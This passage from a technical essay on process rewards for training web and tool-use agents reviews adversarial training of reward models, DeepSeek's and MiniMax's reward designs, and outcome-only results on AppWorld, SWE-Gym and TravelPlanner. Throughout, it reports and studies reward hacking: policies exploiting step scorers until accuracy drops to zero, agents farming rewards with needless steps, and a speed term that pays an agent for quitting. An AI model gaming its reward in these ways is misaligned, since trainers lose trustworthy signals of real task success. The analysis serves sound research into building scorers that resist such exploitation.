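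The adversary began with simple counting mistakes and moved on to subtler ones, such as taking a plain average where the problem needed a weighted one. When the scorer guided four language models on five tests, they were more accurate than with the strongest rival PRM. Juneja and colleagues report an average lead of 3.4 percentage points, but weighting their published results equally gives about 2.3.

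They also used the scorer as a training reward for a 12-billion-parameter model, so this is the closest experiment to training a scorer to resist exploitation before an agent learns from it.

| Reward in training | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME25 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% | 53.0% | 23.3% |
| Correct final answers | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% | 59.8% | 21.0% |
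| Rival PRM | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% | 61.4% | 23.3% |
| Adversarially trained PRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% | 65.7% | 25.3% |

Training with the hardened scorer as the reward gave the highest final accuracy on every test, but final accuracy doesn't show whether the scorer delayed exploitation or gave better guidance from the start.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured exploitation more directly, but with reward models that score whole chat responses. Their adversary searched for responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. They added about 1,000 of these to the training data as bad examples, each paired with an ordinary good response, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find successful attacks.

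Chat models trained against the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many updates as those trained against an ordinary one. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that they could be trained safely for longer. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between scorers is more useful for finding bad examples than as a penalty subtracted from the reward. Among ordinary responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05), so penalising it mostly adds noise. Among the adversary's responses, the correlation was −0.70. But the method misses any response that both reward models wrongly score highly.

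An agent version of this loop would need a reliable way to confirm that the adversary's step is bad. In a simulated shop, the trainer could carry out the step, inspect the basket and order record, and restore the earlier state. On a live website, this is much harder, and mistakes in the check would train the scorer to reject good steps.

### What a hardened scorer can still get wrong

A PRM that resists one adversarial search may still be exploited by a different optimiser. Tiwari and colleagues searched for short strings that would raise PRMs' scores for flawed solutions, and the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM resisted this search. But when Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against the same PRM, the reward reached its maximum within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy could omit the solution entirely, whereas the search could only add text to an existing one.

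Juneja and colleagues' adversary has a similar limit. It changes one step at a time, so it never tests whether the scorer would reward a long series of needless steps. If the checking program accepts a useless step because it contains no error, the adversary loses a point for finding it. For agents, steps that don't advance the task should therefore count as bad. Their scorer also kept missing solutions that used a theorem without meeting its conditions, probably because the adversary rarely produced that error. An agent that places an order before choosing a size makes a similar mistake, so a trainer may have to add such examples by hand.

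Bukharin and colleagues found that performance fell when they added many more than 1,000 adversarial examples, and they suspect that the reward model overfitted to a narrow set of tricks.

A scorer can also become too strict. Suppose a "buy now" button skips the basket and completes the order just as well. If people used the basket in 30 recorded comparisons and the button in 10, a scorer that fits these pairs rates the basket higher 75% of the time. Training on its scores would discourage a shortcut that works. Kim and colleagues use filtering rules to remove some of these false negatives, but acknowledge that the rules can't catch them all. They also saw Web-Shepherd give a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the information the agent needed.

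A trainer can check for this by scoring unusual steps from verified successes and having people review those that the scorer rejects. Tiwari and colleagues recommend looking for exploits by training a policy against the scorer before deploying the scorer. For an agent, the trainer could briefly train a small policy on simulated tasks and check whether verified success rises with the process reward. A short run can still miss exploits that a stronger agent would find later.

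## Does the case against neural process rewards hold for web and tool-use agents?

DeepSeek rejected neural network scores for reasoning and based rewards almost entirely on the final answer. In mathematics the first decision leads to the second, because a program can check little before the answer appears. An agent's environment offers more to check along the way, so a trainer can reject neural step scores and still reward steps. DeepSeek argued that steps are hard to define and judge, and that the policy will exploit the judge unless the trainer devotes resources to retraining it. Some of these reasons are weaker for agents and some are stronger.

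### Steps are easier to separate than to judge

An agent's steps have clear boundaries because each turn ends when the agent acts and the environment responds. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) treats each model response, together with the context before it, as one training sample. But a single response can contain reasoning, a tool call, a change to the stored context and a message to another agent.

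Steps are harder to judge for agents than in mathematics, where a PRM can check whether each line follows from the lines before it. Zhang points out that an agent's actions differ in kind and importance, since choosing the wrong tool can ruin the task while clumsy formatting rarely matters. The value of a search query also depends on what it returns. An agent may fail because it chose badly, because it lacked information that no action could have supplied, or because it sensibly looked for something and found nothing. A scorer that learns only from outcomes tends to penalize the agent in all three cases.

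Hidden state makes this worse. Zhang proves that a text log may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a shop accepts orders through a "buy now" button or the basket, and shows a green badge on half of all visits. The agent sees the badge in a screenshot, but the log keeps only text. It clicks the button when the badge is green, uses the basket otherwise, and every order succeeds. Two different shops fit this log:

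- In one, the button always works and the basket fails when the badge is green. Always using the button would succeed 50 percentage points more often than always using the basket.
- In the other, the basket always works and the button fails without the badge. Always using the button would succeed 50 points less often.

No scorer using only the log can tell these shops apart. To distinguish them, the trainer has to restore the same state, try each action from it, and let the same policy continue. This is possible in a simulated shop but rarely on a live website.

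A stronger judge doesn't solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, rate each proposed action from 0 to 10, and found that it could not give consistently good supervision across tasks, particularly on the tool-calling tasks of BFCL. The judge rated each action before the agent carried it out, so it had less information than a judge that also saw the results.

### Outcomes are often harder to check

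DeepSeek could leave intermediate steps unscored partly because a program could check the final answer. Hu and colleagues argue that graphical interfaces also provide fairly objective evidence, such as a new URL, a changed page structure or a database transaction. That evidence may be incomplete, though. For example, the URL of an order confirmation page shows that the agent ordered something, but not whether it ordered the right item, such as 28-inch pillows.

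Even a reward computed by exact rules may depend on a model. In TravelPlanner, a set of trip-planning tasks, the agent writes its itinerary in prose, and a language model converts it into structured data so that rules can check the budget and other constraints. A mistake in the conversion therefore makes the reward wrong.

If the only available verifier is a language model, training already depends on a learned reward. The web-task judges discussed earlier often marked failures as successes. Leaving out step scores removes one scorer the agent could exploit but keeps the verifier, so DeepSeek's refusal to use neural process rewards offers less protection here than in mathematics.

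### How much longer are agent rollouts?

MiniMax considers outcome rewards insufficient for rollouts of up to 192,000 tokens and thousands of intermediate actions. Many agent tasks are much shorter. The table gives Zhang's typical ranges.

| Task | Tokens | Steps or turns |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 200–800 | 3–10 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME) | 10,000–30,000 or more | 20–100 |
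| Household games and WebShop | 5,000–30,000 | 5–20 |
| WebArena | 30,000–100,000 | 10–30 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 100,000–500,000 or more | 20–100 or more |
| Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100 or more |

A shopping agent makes fewer decisions than a model solving a contest problem, and outcome rewards worked well for DeepSeek on contest problems. An agent's token count also exaggerates the length of its work, because it includes pages and tool results that the agent didn't write and that trainers normally exclude from the update. Zhang adds that no universal rule determines how noise in the update grows with length. The argument from length is therefore strongest for software repair and desktop work. The trailer-editing experiment fits this pattern, since step rewards helped most on its longest tasks.

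Leaving out step scores doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop repeating itself. Zhang cites RAGEN, a project in which agents trained on outcome rewards settled into repetitive, safe behaviour.

### Slow rollouts and the risk of exploitation

MiniMax's *Forge* (2026) describes the company's training system, in which rollouts take from seconds to hours. When a rollout is slow, a trainer wants to learn as much as possible from it. *RSPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for multi-turn agents, notes that training on outcomes alone often converges slowly, but that dense process rewards may be inconsistent with the outcome.

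Slow rollouts also make a scorer harder to retrain, especially when the trainer can't return to an earlier state. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that being unable to return to an earlier state rules out estimating step values from repeated rollouts for robots. The same is true on most live websites.

DeepSeek's warning about exploitation applies fully to web and tool-use agents. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition for process rewards to preserve the best behaviour: every action that maximises the total process reward must also maximise the outcome. A tie between a good action and a worse one violates this condition, because the agent may choose either. The condition applies to totals, so a scorer can rate each step sensibly and still violate it, as the basket loop shows. The condition gives no reason to think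 agents are safer than models that do mathematics. Both Choudhury's household agent and the trailer-editing agent got worse while their process rewards rose.

### What MiniMax rewards

MiniMax nevertheless added process rewards to the training of its M2 models. The reward at step t is

r_t = α · r_process + β · r_speed + r_performance

where r_performance is the reward for the task itself, and α and β set the weights of the other terms. The speed reward falls as completion time rises relative to a reference time. Each step's return is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, minus a baseline for the rollout.

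The process term covers behaviours that MiniMax chose in advance. It penalises mixing languages and badly formatted tool calls, and rewards well-structured intermediate reasoning. A program can detect both penalised behaviours. DeepSeek used a count of words in the target language as a reward, and a parser can reject a malformed call. MiniMax does not say whether a rule or a model scores the structure of the reasoning. *Forge*, which describes the same design for the earlier M2.5 model, gives only penalties as examples.

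MiniMax therefore disagrees with DeepSeek more about whether rewarding outcomes is enough than about whether to trust neural step scores. MiniMax can apply the penalties it names without a model that judges whether a search or a click was a good idea. But these penalties also give the agent little information about which action moved the task forward, even though MiniMax says it uses them because that is hard to determine.

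Like the penalties discussed earlier, these are hard to farm. The reward for structure is riskier, because an agent could collect it by adding tidy but unnecessary steps. The speed reward discourages this, but the formula adds it whether or not the task succeeds, so an agent could earn more by stopping immediately. Suppose the speed reward is 1 for stopping immediately and 0.5 for working at the usual pace, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Stopping earns β, while working earns p + 0.5β on average. Stopping therefore earns more whenever β exceeds 2p, which is 0.2 for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time. The trainer should also give the speed reward only once per rollout, because giving it at every step would favour longer rollouts.

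### Denser rewards without a neural scorer

If the environment can check partial progress, a trainer can give more feedback without a learned score. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) tested this in TextWorld, a text adventure whose program can reward intermediate steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that started at a 29% success rate. PPO, unlike RLOO, trains a second model to predict future reward.

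| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (completion only) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

The densest reward beat the completion reward with both algorithms. But the middle setting eliminated PPO's entire gain, so more frequent rewards don't reliably help, even when a program supplies them.

The same researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on SWE-Gym, a set of real programming tasks. In two runs, models wrote the tests that determined the reward.

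| Reward | Score after training |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 4.0% |
| All real tests passed, or nothing | 4.2% |
| Share of real tests passed | 22.0% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

This is the strongest result against all-or-nothing rewards for agents, and it also favours real tests over a model's substitute for them. But the comparison gives an advantage to the best run, which was trained to raise the share of tests passed. Wang and Ammanabrolu describe their SWE-Gym measure as that same share, although the results table labels the scores as success rates. The evaluation also used only 25 tasks. The agent clearly learned to pass more tests, but the number of complete repairs may have risen less.

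In TravelPlanner, partial credit made much less difference. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared four rewards at three model sizes. All four come from rule checks on the final itinerary, so none scores individual steps:

- The densest adds the shares of common-sense rules and user requirements that the plan meets, a bonus for meeting every item in each group, and a bonus for complete success.
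- A sparser one keeps only the three bonuses.
- The sparsest pays for complete success alone.
- A staged reward starts with the densest and ends with the sparsest.

| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Densest | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Bonuses only | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
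| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

Wu and colleagues' results are weak evidence for their conclusion that rewarding success alone is suboptimal. That reward never came first, but it trailed the best one by only 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points. With 1,000 test tasks, these gaps are at most about 1.5 standard errors, and differences between training runs add further uncertainty. The best reward also changed with model size, so the results don't identify one denser reward that trainers should always prefer.

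The last column gives average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions that the agent hadn't trained on. The densest reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.2 points, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model becoming too specialised. But density alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the success-only reward also lowered accuracy, by 3.2 points, while the reward of intermediate density raised it slightly.

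Success-only training had a good start in this experiment because the models had already learned from 1,198 successful rollouts by a stronger model before reinforcement learning began. Even the smallest model then succeeded 6.9% of the time. At that rate, about 44% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success if attempts were independent. On SWE-Gym, with a starting rate of 4%, 28% of groups would contain one, and fewer if complete repairs were rarer than the share of tests passed suggests.

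### The case for outcomes alone

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that outcome rewards appear inadequate because trainers use them badly. With n rollouts of a task that the agent completes with probability p, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a task has a 5% success rate, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 34% with eight rollouts and 81% with 32. Pu and colleagues therefore sample more rollouts instead of adding step rewards. They also try to stop the policy from drifting as it trains repeatedly on a small set of tasks. They make one update per batch, keep a KL penalty against the starting model, and weight every agent-written token equally so that tokens in long rollouts aren't down-weighted.

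Pu and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps and hidden tests check the final state. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on only 90 tasks, and its success rate on the standard test set rose from 32.4% to 83.2%, averaged over four attempts with up to 100 turns each. In February 2026 it topped the public leaderboard. With the 50-turn limit used in training, it reached 79.5%. The next table shows how that figure changed when they altered one part of the method.

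| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch instead of one | −17.4 |
| 8 rollouts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No KL penalty | −7.0 |
| Hardest tasks removed | −6.0 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | −5.4 |
| Reward for the share of tests passed | −1.8 |

The small effect in the last row shows that this agent didn't need partial credit. With one run per variant, it isn't good evidence that partial credit does harm. It is even weaker evidence about learned step scores, because the denser reward still came from tests at the end of the rollout. Pu and colleagues also tried partial credit only with 32 rollouts per task, where their theory predicts little need for it. A run with eight rollouts and partial credit would show whether denser rewards can make up for small groups. Their eight-rollout run also used only a quarter as much data, as they acknowledge.

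Their approach also worked on software repair, where it raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%. The reward depended only on the outcome, except that a rollout with no usable patch received −0.2 instead of 0. This agent succeeded far more often at the start of training than Wang and Ammanabrolu's did, which may explain why all-or-nothing rewards worked for one and not the other, though the models and tasks also differed.

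These results don't directly contradict MiniMax. Pu and colleagues trained with limits of about 32,000 tokens on AppWorld and 36,000 on software repair, less than a fifth of the 192,000 tokens that concern MiniMax. Nobody in these comparisons trained an agent on outcomes alone at that length.

Outcome-only training also shifts time and compute from the scorer to the rollouts. The AppWorld run used 259,200 rollouts, with 2,880 per update for 90 updates. Running that many 50-turn rollouts on live websites would take nine days with 50 browsers and three seconds per turn, as in the earlier estimate.

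### Agents that repair mistakes instead of avoiding them

An outcome reward is the same whether an agent does a task correctly the first time or makes a mistake and fixes it. To find out what a model learns from this, Zhu and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after outcome-only training by having both versions act from identical states. They used two tasks in which they could measure the quality of each step: FrozenLake, a grid game for which a program can calculate the value of every move, and a programming task in which tests can score every draft.

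The trained model chose better actions in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the programming states. After the researchers introduced a mistake, those shares rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. The model had become better at recovering from mistakes, but not at making individual decisions in general. During training on the programming task, the outcome reward rose by 0.331 while average step quality fell by 0.097.

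This matters when an agent has few turns. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded, with a quarter of the usual turns and with all of them. In the "varied limits" runs, Zhu and colleagues still used only outcome rewards but varied the turn limit across tasks during training and told the agent how many turns remained.

| Task and turns allowed | Untrained | Outcome only | Outcome only, varied limits |
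|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| FrozenLake, 100% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Programming, 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| Programming, 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| Tool calls (BFCL), 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| Tool calls (BFCL), 100% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |

Exact step rewards also helped on FrozenLake, especially when the agent had few turns, but the trainer could calculate them only because the game's rules were fully known. On BFCL, where they could not be calculated, GiGPO and PPO, which use outcomes to assign finer-grained credit, did about as well as plain GRPO. Varying the turn limit was therefore the more practical remedy, and it needed no scorer that the agent could exploit.

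A tighter limit discourages slow repairs, but it doesn't teach the agent which mistakes are permanent. An agent can still order the wrong pillows on its first turn, cancel them and order the right ones within the limit. If cancelling isn't free, the verifier should check the whole order history and reject any rollout with a wrong order, even if the final order is correct.

### When the refusal carries over

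The starting success rate gives a trainer a way to estimate whether outcomes alone will provide enough signal. For small p, Pu and colleagues' formula gives the group size needed for a share τ of groups to contain both results:

n ≈ log(1 − τ) / log(1 − p)

For 80% of groups to contain at least one success, each group needs about 8 rollouts at a success rate of 20%, 32 at 5%, 160 at 1% and 1,600 at 0.1%. This assumes that attempts are independent. The success rate should come from the hardest tasks the trainer wants the agent to learn, since an average can hide tasks the agent never completes.

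DeepSeek's decision not to use neural process rewards also makes sense for web and tool-use agents when the agent can produce these mixed groups within the training budget, the trainer can reset the environment, and a program checks the complete result. The simulated pillow shop meets these conditions if the agent already completes a few percent of its orders. The AppWorld result is encouraging but inconclusive for much longer rollouts, such as those in MiniMax's system.

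If successes are too rare or rollouts too slow, outcome rewards alone are no longer a good default, but the objection to neural scorers can still apply. The trainer can first look for progress that a program can check, such as tests passed or the right item in the basket. These rewards still need safeguards to keep the agent from looping or getting credit repeatedly for the same progress.

Avoiding neural process rewards is hardest when the agent rarely succeeds and no program can recognise partial progress, as in open-ended research or creative editing. A learned step score may then be the only early guidance available. Its mistakes are also hardest to detect on these tasks, because the trainer has few verified successes to check the scores against.
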